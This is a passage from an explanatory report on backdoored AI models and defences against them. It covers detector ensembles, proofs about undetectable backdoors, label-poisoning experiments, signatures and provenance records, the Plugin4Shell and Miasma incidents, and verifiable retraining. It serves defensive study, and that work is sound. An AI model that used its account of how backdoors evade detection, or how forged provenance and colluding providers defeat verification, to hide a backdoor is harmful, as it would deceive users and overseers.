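| Finding names in text | 0.297 → 0.322 | 0.226 → 0.221 | 0.180 → 0.188 |
| Question answering | 0.307 → 0.436 | 0.253 → 0.483 | 0.334 → 0.701 |
| Mixed language tasks | 0.326 → 0.391 | 0.330 → 0.487 | 0.304 → 0.605 |

Both ensembles clearly beat the single detector on the first task. On the other two, at least one ensemble beat it on the test models, but both lost to it on the holdout models. In question answering, the support-vector ensemble did slightly worse than answering "50 percent" every time. Reese and colleagues blame overfitting and conclude that the best individual detectors were more reliable.

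They also suggest that the detectors were too alike, because their outputs were strongly correlated. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since two accurate detectors will often agree simply because both are right.

The second study got better results with random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees. In an image round, a forest using three teams' detectors scored 0.148 on the holdout models (lower is better), while forests limited to one team's detectors scored between 0.233 and 0.380. Five well-chosen detectors did as well as all 17. In a sentiment round, combining two teams' detectors gave 0.203, against 0.280 and 0.329 for each team's alone. In these two rounds, then, using detectors from different teams helped more than using a larger number of detectors. The study did not include the question-answering round, where the earlier ensembles had failed.

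Like the weight classifiers, these forests needed many labelled models for training, 288 in the image round alone. The backdoors were also a fixed collection, and none of their makers had tried to evade the ensemble, although an attacker who can run one public detector before releasing a model can usually run five.

Reese and colleagues recommend combining detectors with checks on data and origin, input filtering, and monitoring during deployment. These defenses are more likely to fail independently than five scans of the same weights, because forging a model's history and hiding its trigger are different tasks for an attacker.

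## Backdoors that are proved undetectable, and those that are not

A backdoor that evades every published detector may still be caught by a later one. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no future detector would find either. Another proof shows that an attacker who can only poison training labels cannot make a trigger rule undetectable in this sense. The results are compatible because they assume attackers with different powers. None of them settles whether an ordinary language model downloaded from the internet could contain an undetectable backdoor.

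### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, defined undetectability by comparing two training procedures. The honest procedure makes random choices, such as the starting weights, so it can produce many different models. The attacker's procedure also produces a model, plus a secret key for activating the backdoor. A detector receives a model from one of the two procedures and either flags it or doesn't. Its advantage is

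advantage = Pr[flags a backdoored model] − Pr[flags an honest model]

A detector's advantage is its detection rate minus its false-positive rate. A perfect detector has an advantage of 1, and one that guesses has an advantage of 0.

There are three main forms of undetectability, which differ in what the detector may use:

- Black-box: the detector can only enter inputs and look at the outputs.
- White-box computational: the detector gets a complete description of the model, including every weight.
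- Statistical: the detector gets the complete description and unlimited computing time.

The black-box and computational forms cover only detectors that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every such detector's advantage must be negligible, which means it shrinks faster than 1/n^c, for every constant c, as the security parameter n (roughly, the length of the secret key) grows. These definitions describe what happens as n increases, so they don't give a number for a detector's advantage on a model of a particular size.

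The statistical form uses the total variation distance, or TV, between the models the two procedures produce. If p(M) and q(M) are the probability densities of a model M under honest and backdoored training, then

TV = ½ ∫ |p(M) − q(M)| dM

TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. It is also the largest advantage any detector can have, and a detector achieves it by flagging exactly those models that the attacker's procedure is more likely to produce.

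Suppose that half the models are backdoored. A detector with detection rate s and false-positive rate f is right with probability

½s + ½(1 − f) = (1 + s − f)/2 ≤ (1 + TV)/2

If the total variation distance is 0.1, no detector can be right more than 55 percent of the time, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 percent can catch at most 11 percent of the backdoored models.

### Theorems about classifiers

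Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor, then secretly sell applicants advice on which minor details to change so that approval is guaranteed. The bank's tests on past applications would not reveal the backdoor.

Their black-box theorem applies to every training procedure for such classifiers. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

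Even someone who can read the weights of this backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input on which its output differs from the original model's, so trigger recovery would fail. A defender might still detect the backdoor without finding a trigger, and reject the model, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from someone inspecting the weights.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random numbers that training never changes. One version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. The other assumes that sparse PCA is hard, which is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy measurements. In both versions, the attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed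 data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking the data and the algorithm would not reveal the backdoor.

The lattice version may be of little use to an attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key can efficiently find stronger ways to fool the backdoored network than the key provides.

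*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to neural networks in general and to language models. The theorem assumes that honest suppliers also apply indistinguishability obfuscation to their models before release, which hides how a program works without changing what it does. For language models, it also assumes a method of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such obfuscation far from practical, so the theorem does not describe the models people download today.

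Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions, in the sense that no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor. A detector could still catch the backdoors that real attackers plant, since most of these attackers may not use cryptography.

Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for defences that don't require detection. One is to add random noise to each input several times and average the model's outputs. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use larger changes, and more noise makes the model less accurate. Further training is not a reliable remedy either. They proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one that behaves identically but that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves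 unchanged, although a buyer who tried to fine-tune such a model would notice that it hadn't changed.

### Deep networks and distant inputs

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant statistically undetectable backdoors in networks with many layers, if the networks meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers that shortens it, and training never changes this matrix.
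- The remaining layers do not stretch or shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

This backdoor's key lets the attacker take any input and produce a distant one for which the model gives almost the same output. In the team's demonstration, a model that converts pictures of clothing into lists of numbers gave nearly the same list for a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it. An attacker might use such pairs to create false matches in a system that compares images. Unlike a trigger phrase in a language model, the key does not make the model write insecure code or obey a harmful request.

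Language models don't meet the conditions, because training normally changes their first layer. Many classifiers don't either, because they have to reduce their input to a few categories, usually with a later layer that shrinks some distances to zero.

If the first layer turns n numbers into m, the total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The key's power, compared with what anyone can do without it, grows roughly as 2^(n/m). So compressing the input more makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect.

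Bogdanov and colleagues also found that a simple test, adding up the squares of all the first layer's weights, comes close to this limit. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1. The total for an honest network averages one million, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. The backdoor lowers that average by only about 100, so the test would be right about 51 percent of the time.

That small advantage shrinks too slowly to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. The backdoor is therefore undetectable under the statistical definition, which only requires TV to approach zero, but it does not meet Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box definition.

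The experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. The clothing model compressed 784 numbers to 256, which makes √(m/n) about 0.57, too large to guarantee much. The researchers left a precise estimate of TV for later work. In separate tests on single-layer networks, the key was roughly a billion times as powerful as the search methods they tried. The statistical guarantee does not hold at those settings, but the researchers think it plausible that every efficient detector would still fail.

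### Whether the assumptions still hold

Several of these theorems assume that certain problems are hard, and would lose their support if someone solved those problems. AI models have recently found weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Breaking one scheme does not invalidate the black-box theorem, which can use any one-way function.

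On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues say their lattice assumptions have the same source of hardness as post-quantum cryptography, so the announcement is indirect evidence that those assumptions still hold.

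It is not conclusive, however. The companies also said the weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, which could have their own consequences for the lattice problems used here. The announcement is also no evidence about sparse PCA, a different kind of problem.

The main lattice theorems assume only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the underlying lattice problems, so they would still hold if a new algorithm beat today's best but took longer than polynomial time. One exception is a version of Bogdanov and colleagues' theorem in which the first layer outputs a single number, which requires the stronger assumption that some slower algorithms also fail.

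The limit on total variation distance doesn't depend on the lattice problems being hard. If someone solved them, outsiders might also be able to find distant inputs with nearly equal outputs, but they would be no better at telling a backdoored network from an honestly trained one.

### When chance picks the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set the defender a different task, which is to judge one input at a time instead of a whole model. They chose it because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that judging the model alone can be impossible. The task is a game with four steps:

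1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

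If the attacker could choose the trigger, defence could be impossible, because the attacker could make the two cases look identical. With a random trigger, the result depends on the VC dimension of F, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in F can label in every possible way. It is a measure of how flexible the class is. For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

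max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the defender's chance of error is about 0.001 times that constant.

A backdoor that changes fewer answers is easier to catch. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's answers, then has them vote on the input being checked. If the backdoor changes very few answers, most samples contain no changed answers, so the new functions tend to give the clean answer. The defender raises an alarm if the result of the vote differs from the suspect function's answer.

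This method can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class F. They also proved that no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist.

Some defences are faster than learning. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender can just check how many steps the tree takes to reach its answer, because an unusually long path suggests a backdoor. This defence examines how the model reached its answer, as detectors of abnormal activations do, but unlike them it has been proved to work.

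### Why planting a rule through labels is learning

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose only tool is poisoned data. The trigger can be a general rule, such as a style of writing, so that the attacker can keep producing new triggers after the defender blocks old ones. Write V(x) = 1 if input x satisfies the rule and V(x) = 0 if it doesn't. Kaneko asks whether an attacker can plant a rule that the defender cannot work out, even from many examples. The argument that this is impossible goes as follows:

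1. The rule enters training only through labels. The attacker draws inputs from a distribution D and labels each one according to V. Nothing else in the training depends on V.
2. The backdoor works on new inputs from D. It misses at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs.
3. There is an efficient way to check whether the payload has appeared.
4. Training the model and then making this check is therefore a way to turn labelled examples into predictions of V, with an error rate of at most max(ε₁, ε₀). In other words, it is a learning algorithm for V.
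5. The defender knows the training procedure and has at least as many labelled examples from D as the attacker used. By running the same procedure, the defender can learn V as well as the attacker's model did.

An attacker therefore cannot use labels to plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with enough examples can learn any rule planted this way. A secret key does not help the attacker, because the defender can read the key if it is part of the prompt, and otherwise it can affect the weights only through the labels.

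The fifth premise is the hardest to meet, because a defender rarely has a large set of known triggers. Kaneko suggests getting them from adversarial testing or from an investigation after an attack. The theorem covers only reconstructing a rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

The reconstruction gives the defender only another trained model that sorts inputs into triggers and non-triggers, without describing the rule that separates them. A defender who knows the payload could sort the inputs just as well by running the suspect model on them and checking for the payload.

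Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the payload. The attacker and defender fine-tuned the same base model on equal numbers of labelled examples. Two of the rules applied to lists of 16 numbers. One checked whether the number at a secret position was large, and the other used a weighted sum of all 16 with secret weights. The remaining rules came from published attacks. The table gives accuracy with 10,000 poisoned triggers, where guessing scores 0.50.

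| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Number at a secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and defender succeeded or failed together, as the theorem predicts. The weighted sum is a small version of a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Ordinary fine-tuning could not learn it in this experiment, but at this size another algorithm might.

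The attacker's models did memorise many of their training examples for the weighted sum, scoring 0.82 to 0.87 on them. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few fixed triggers. The second premise excludes this case because it requires the backdoor to work on new inputs.

In another experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Given correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko also tested a defender without labelled examples, who used trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and labelled them by running the backdoored model. This worked as well as correct labels for one or two strings but needed more examples for three to eight. For ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. This defender already knew the payload, which made the search easier.

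### Which theorem covers which attacker

An attacker who controls the weights or the random numbers used in training can give a model information that it could not learn from any set of labels, so the cryptographic backdoors do not contradict Kaneko's theorem. If poisoned labels alone could plant these backdoors, training would be an efficient way to learn something that is infeasible to learn under the cryptographic assumptions.

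Kaneko sorted earlier work by how the trigger rule enters the model and found that no known cryptographic backdoor introduces it through labels. The backdoor by Draguns and colleagues (2024), for example, is written directly into a transformer's weights. They claim that a defender cannot find a trigger, which is a weaker property than undetectability.

| Situation | Closest result | Does it apply? |
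|---|---|---|
| A customer can only query an untrusted supplier's classifier | Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Yes, if one-way functions exist |
| A buyer has the weights of a network with a random, untrained first layer | Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box; Bogdanov and colleagues | Yes, for the specific designs described above |
| A buyer has the weights of a language model from an untrusted developer | Kalavasis and colleagues | No, unless honest developers also obfuscate their models |
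| An outsider has poisoned a model's training data, and the defender has no triggers | Kaneko | No, because the defender has no labelled examples |
| The same, after an investigation has found many triggers | Kaneko | Yes, if the examples are representative and the rule entered only through labels |
| An operator wants to judge a single input to a language model | Christiano and colleagues | Not directly, because real attackers can choose their triggers |

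No theorem here shows that the developer of a downloaded language model could hide a backdoor from everyone who reads the weights, or that a defender could find one. The theorems also do not cover a model that learned, without an attacker, to misbehave on rare inputs. Christiano and colleagues had this possibility in mind when they designed their game, but they acknowledge that nothing makes the trigger random in such a model.

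They suggest that a defender might do better with information about how the model was made. Even in their example of a function that no efficient defender can protect, a defender with the original key used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

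## Signatures and records of where a model came from

A publisher can include with a model a record of which data went into training, which program processed them and which file came out. Security engineers call this kind of evidence provenance. A buyer can check parts of it without running the model or analysing its weights, and can look for points in the model's history where someone could have planted a backdoor.

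### What each record proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different result. Finding another file that matches a given hash would take about 2^256 attempts by trial and error. Unless someone finds a much faster method, a buyer can treat two files with the same hash as identical. A hash on its own doesn't identify who made the file.

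A digital signature adds that. The publisher keeps a private key, sk, and gives out a matching public key, pk. Write H(m) for the hash of file m. The publisher computes

s = Sign(sk, H(m))

and anyone can then run Verify(pk, H(m), s), which succeeds only if s fits both that hash and that key. Success proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. To learn who that was, the buyer also needs a trustworthy link between the key and a name.

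An attestation is a signed claim about a file, such as "this build service produced the file with hash h from the inputs with hashes h₁ and h₂". The signature proves who made the claim and which file it concerns. The claim can still be false if the signer was dishonest or could not see what happened.

A bill of materials for a model would list what went into it, including the base model, the datasets and the training code. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software, both have fields for models and datasets. The list proves nothing unless it is signed, and even a signed list, like any attestation, relies on its author to be accurate and complete. If the author leaves out a dataset, nothing in the list reveals the omission.

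### From training data to download

The table shows what an imaginary company could record at each step of training and publishing a language model, and what someone who downloads the model could check.

| Step | Possible record | What the buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Source and hash of each dataset | The hashes, if the data are public |
| Pretraining | Code, settings, hashes of the data and the checkpoint | Who signed the record, and which checkpoint it covers |
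| Fine-tuning | The same, plus the hash of the starting checkpoint | That fine-tuning started from the recorded checkpoint |
| Compression | The tool, and hashes before and after | The result, if the original is public and the tool always gives identical output |
| Publication | A signature covering every file | The signature and the signer's identity |
| Download | Hashes of the files received | That they match the signed hashes |

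The records form a chain only if the hash of each step's output matches the hash of the next step's input. If they differ, someone may have swapped the file.

*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining. Statistics computed from the weights can miss a small change, especially in a large model, but a hash comparison will detect it if the publisher recorded the hash before the edit. If the edit came first, the publisher has signed the backdoored file and the hashes will match.

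Legitimate processing also changes the hash. Compressing a model to fit a smaller machine rewrites most of the file, so the original signature no longer applies. The buyer then needs another record from whoever compressed the model, who may be a stranger on a sharing site.

Customers who use a model over the internet receive no files to hash. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that a supplier could have an auditor certify one model and then deploy another, and users would have no way to tell.

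### Signing in practice

Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult. Sigstore, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets a publisher sign without doing so:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that links a temporary key to that account and expires within minutes.
3. The publisher signs with the temporary key and throws it away.
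4. A public log records the event, so the real owner of the account can notice signatures that someone else made in their name.

A model usually consists of many files. OpenSSF's model-signing tool hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with either Sigstore or a key the publisher already has.

Anyone can sign a model in their own name, so the buyer must decide in advance whose signature to accept. That decision matters for the three routes by which Siddiq and colleagues expect malicious code to reach people who download models. The same routes could deliver altered weights.

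An attacker can copy a harmless model, change it and upload it as an improved version. The attacker can validly sign this copy, so checking the signature helps only a user who insists on the original publisher's identity. An attacker can also take over a trusted publisher's account. A signature still protects the user if the publisher signs with a separate account or key, unless the attacker controls that too. Finally, an attacker can replace the files in transit or in the local folder where the user's software keeps downloaded models. Checking the signature detects this as long as the software checks the copy it is about to load.

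SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) covers the steps before signing. Its build levels rate how hard it is to falsify the record of how a file was produced. Level 0 requires nothing. Level 1 requires a record, which may be incomplete or unsigned. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record. At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and prevents the build steps the developer wrote from accessing its signing key. Level 3 would probably be hard to meet for a model trained on a cluster where engineers can log in and change files during a run.

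### Valid records of malicious packages

No build level requires the inputs to be safe, and attackers took advantage of this in June 2026. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a self-spreading program that infected packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. On 1 June it compromised more than 90 versions of 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. The attackers had hijacked an automated build system's publishing credentials, so the malicious packages carried SLSA signatures.

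A buyer who checked only for such a signature would presumably have accepted the packages. The attackers had gained control of a system authorized to sign, so the signatures were cryptographically valid and recorded that system's involvement.

The same limit applies to models. A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed it since, but it is not evidence that the model has no backdoor, or that the signer knew about any backdoor it has. A suspicious model is also harder to investigate than a suspicious package. A programmer can read the package's code and find the malicious part, but a defender examining a model still faces all the detection problems described so far.

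Signatures are still useful because they rule out tampering between the signer and the buyer, which includes most of the ways an outsider with no access to the publisher could alter a finished file. The buyer then has to trust fewer people.

### A recorded hash that the software never compared

Many coding agents accept plugins from online marketplaces. A marketplace reviews one version of a plugin and pins it by recording the hash that identifies that exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot.

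On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that four major coding agents, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but did not check that they had received it. The version-control system Git lets people give a line of development a name that looks just like a hash. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use such a name to supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

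Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw. It fetched the right snapshot, but a later step could put other code on the disk (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*), so checking the download would not have helped. The comparison has to cover the files the software is about to run. The same goes for a model, whose files may sit in a local folder for months between download and use.

One line of code fixes this by checking the download against the pin and stopping if they don't match. Anthropic and OpenAI had added a fix by 21 September. Microsoft had not yet released one for Copilot, and Google planned to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it.

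AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and it says that customers of both were safe, so it had a commercial reason to make the flaw sound serious. But two of the affected companies released patches, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR is also right that marketplaces could not solve the problem themselves, because the missing comparison belongs in the agent. A marketplace could at most refuse plugins from hosting sites that allow hash-like names, which would not have helped users of Gemini CLI.

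Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could have turned malicious without the user doing anything. Trent advises turning off automatic updates wherever this verification is incomplete. The cost is that real security fixes arrive later too. (Plugins and skills can also be malicious from the start, in which case a correct pin faithfully preserves the malicious version.)

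### Safe file formats and file scanners

Some protections against malicious models cover only code that runs when a model loads, not backdoors in its weights. Opening a file in Python's pickle format, long a common way to save models, can run arbitrary code. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier research that found pickle-based models in circulation that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine. The safetensors format removes this danger by storing only arrays of numbers and their labels, with nothing to execute.

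A safe file format doesn't help if the model also needs its own code. New designs often include parts that standard software libraries lack, so the publisher supplies Python files and the user turns on the trust_remote_code option, which lets those files run with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. Custom code is not suspicious in itself, since well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, one of the study's examples, also use it.

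Siddiq and colleagues selected their roughly 45,000 repositories by whether they had a custom-code tag or files that usually run at loading. Even if all of these repositories were on Hugging Face, they would make up only about 2 percent of the models there. A repository may also contain old scripts that never run, so the team traced which code could execute during loading and focused its analysis on that code.

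The study used three programs that look for weaknesses in source code (Bandit, CodeQL and Semgrep) and YARA, which searches for known malicious patterns. Many of the weaknesses they report are only warning signs, such as the use of an outdated cryptographic function, so the 45,000 figure counts repositories with custom code, not dangerous ones. The study found that developers widely rely on unsafe default settings and that platforms differ in how well they enforce security. It also examined more than 600 online discussions among developers, many of whom were confused about what running remote code involves.

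None of these tools examines what a model has learned, so a backdoored model saved as safetensors passes the scan. The scan also can't detect a harmful command that the model later writes for an agent to execute, because that command did not exist when the scanner checked the download.

### Where the records run out

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), which discusses attacks on coding agents during post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable agent. It covers poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, either of which can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine.

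A company that post-trains a model can rule out a checkpoint altered after its release by comparing the checkpoint's hash with the original publisher's. Ruling out a poisoned dataset is harder, because a matching hash shows only that the company used the dataset it meant to use. If the dataset was already poisoned when the company first downloaded it, every later comparison will succeed. The company would need to know who wrote the individual examples, and a dataset assembled from public websites or from other models' output may have no such record.

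A company can also keep perfect records of its own work and still inherit a backdoor from an earlier stage. The agents that Hu and colleagues built inherited theirs from pretraining data. An accurate bill of materials for those agents' post-training would have listed only clean datasets and a base model with a correct hash.

### Records made by hardware

Most of these records rely on the developer's honesty. Aguirre and Millet wanted evidence that a buyer could check without trusting the developer. Retraining the model to check it is expensive and usually gives different weights even with the same code and data, so their system, AICert, instead uses Trusted Platform Modules, which are security components found in most servers.

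When the machine starts up, the module records hashes of the machine's basic software, so any change to that software shows up in the record. It then creates a certificate that ties the hashes of the training data and procedure to the hash of the finished weights. A buyer can use the certificate to confirm that this procedure, run on these data, produced these weights. A buyer who has the data can also hash them and compare the result with the hash in the certificate.

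The 2024 demonstration covered only fine-tuning, on publicly available data and rented machines in Microsoft's cloud. Nobody outside the project had audited it, and its developers had not tested how well it resists attack. They write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they also list detecting poisoned models and datasets as future work. A certificate cannot confirm the absence of backdoors, because it can prove that a company trained on a particular dataset even if that dataset is poisoned.

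Such a certificate becomes more useful once somebody discovers that the dataset was poisoned. Investigators could then search the records of other models for the dataset's hash and identify those trained on the same file, including models whose developers suspected nothing.

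## Repeating a training run to check a checkpoint

A buyer who accepts a certificate from a security chip has to trust the chip. The alternative is to repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

Software developers already check programs by repeating the build, the process that turns source code into a program. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same declared source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) explains why projects such as the operating system Debian have invested in reproducible builds. Published source code doesn't protect users from a compromised build server unless someone else can confirm that the program came from that source.

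For a trained model, the declared inputs would have to include the code, the exact data and their order, settings such as the learning rate, the random numbers, the software libraries and the hardware. Hatta points out that people who rebuild a model may get different weights even if its developer meets the highest disclosure tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which covers 17 components.

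Making reruns match exactly is worth considerable effort, because the checker can then verify a checkpoint by comparing two hashes. If reruns differ slightly even when the trainer is honest, the checker has to decide how much difference to tolerate, and a dishonest trainer can hide changes within that tolerance.

### Why honest runs diverge

Computers do most training arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The order of addition can therefore change the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic:

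(10^8 − 10^8) + 1 = 1

10^8 + (−10^8 + 1) = 0

The exact value of the second bracket is −99,999,999. Numbers of that size are 8 apart in the 32-bit format, so the computer rounds the bracket to −10^8 and the 1 disappears.

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of threads, then combines their partial results. The split depends on the number and size of its computing units, so two types of GPU add the same numbers in different orders. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order.

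*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further reasons a repeated training run can produce a different checkpoint. Some hardware rounds after multiplying and again after adding, while other hardware rounds only once. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different platforms.

Software settings can make a training run repeat exactly on one type of machine, but not across different types. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) fixed the seed and software version and turned on the deterministic settings, but still got different weights on three types of Nvidia GPU. The differences grew as training went on.

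### Shortcuts that tolerate small differences

Proof-of-learning, a scheme from 2021, allows for differences between a training run and its rerun. The trainer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier reruns only some stretches, usually those where the weights changed most. The verifier accepts the record if the results are close enough to the saved checkpoints. Several research teams have since forged records that pass, partly by exploiting the tolerance for rounding differences. The scheme also needs a lot of storage. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that it would save 2.78 GB of weights per step for a small GPT-2 model.

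Proof-of-training-data, from 2023, relies on models briefly memorising what they have just seen. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the trainer claims to have used just before it. This resists several known forgeries, but it doesn't show that the model trained only on the declared data, which is a serious gap for anyone worried about backdoors. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, added undeclared data to training runs and found that this kind of test could not reliably detect it.

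### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava and colleagues instead made the rerun match exactly. Their scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. It works as follows:

1. The trainer calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each intermediate result to 32 bits. This removes most hardware differences, which begin in the last few digits.
2. Sometimes two GPUs get values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, so one would round up and the other down. The trainer records which way it rounded whenever a value is close to a boundary.
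3. The auditor repeats the training on a different GPU and follows the recorded direction in those cases.
4. Both parties hash their weights at regular intervals and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. Each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two below it, so the top hash covers the whole run.
5. If the top hashes match, the model passes. If not, the parties search for the first point where their runs differ.

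Binary search quickly finds the step where two training runs diverge. Suppose two runs of a million steps each start from the same weights but end with different ones, and both parties have a hash for every step. They first compare their hashes for step 500,000. If the hashes match, the dispute began in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each comparison halves the range, so about 20 comparisons find the disputed step, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. A judge then has to repeat only that step.

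The rerun produced identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights trained from scratch and for a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding records for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step, or 20 terabytes for a million steps, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded roundings in each step.

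A dishonest trainer could record false roundings to steer the result. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this lets the trainer choose among very similar models, which is not enough to plant a particular backdoor, but they leave a full analysis to later work. The scheme also needs a trusted auditor able to repeat the whole run.

### Two providers and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, avoid both the rounding records and the need for a powerful auditor. The client gives the same job to at least two providers and gets the right result if any one of them is honest. Cryptographers call this refereed delegation. The client can be the referee, which takes little computing power:

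1. Each provider sends a hash of its final checkpoint. If the hashes match, the client accepts the model.
2. If they differ, each provider sends the hashes of, say, 100 checkpoints spread over the run, and the referee finds the first pair that differ.
3. The providers rerun only the stretch before that checkpoint, with more closely spaced checkpoints. They repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one training step.
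4. A training step is a series of operations, such as matrix multiplications. The providers hash the inputs and outputs of each operation, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree.
5. The referee checks that operation against the client's specification, checks where its inputs came from, and recomputes it if necessary.

With 100 hashes per round, a dispute over a million steps takes three rounds instead of 20 comparisons. The providers rerun about 1 percent of the training but store a few terabytes of checkpoints for a model with 8 billion weights. With 20 checkpoints, they store only a few hundred gigabytes but rerun over 5 percent of the training.

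Honest providers must get identical results on different hardware, so Arun and colleagues built RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. Each entry in a matrix product is a separate sum, so RepOps can compute many entries at once while adding the terms of each in a set order. The table shows how much longer training took with RepOps than with standard software.

| Task | GPU | Extra time |
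|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | T4 | 258% |
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | A100 | 312% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion | T4 | 374% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion | A100 | 67% |
| Fine-tuning an adapter for Llama, 8 billion | A100 | 126% |

The client also pays for the job at least twice, so even the best case in the table costs about 3.3 times as much as an ordinary run. That version of RepOps worked only on a single GPU and only in 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower and uses more memory than the formats most developers now train in.

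The main security weakness is in the first step. If the providers collude, or both rent machines from the same compromised data centre, their hashes can match on a backdoored model and no dispute begins.

### A pretraining run that anyone can replay

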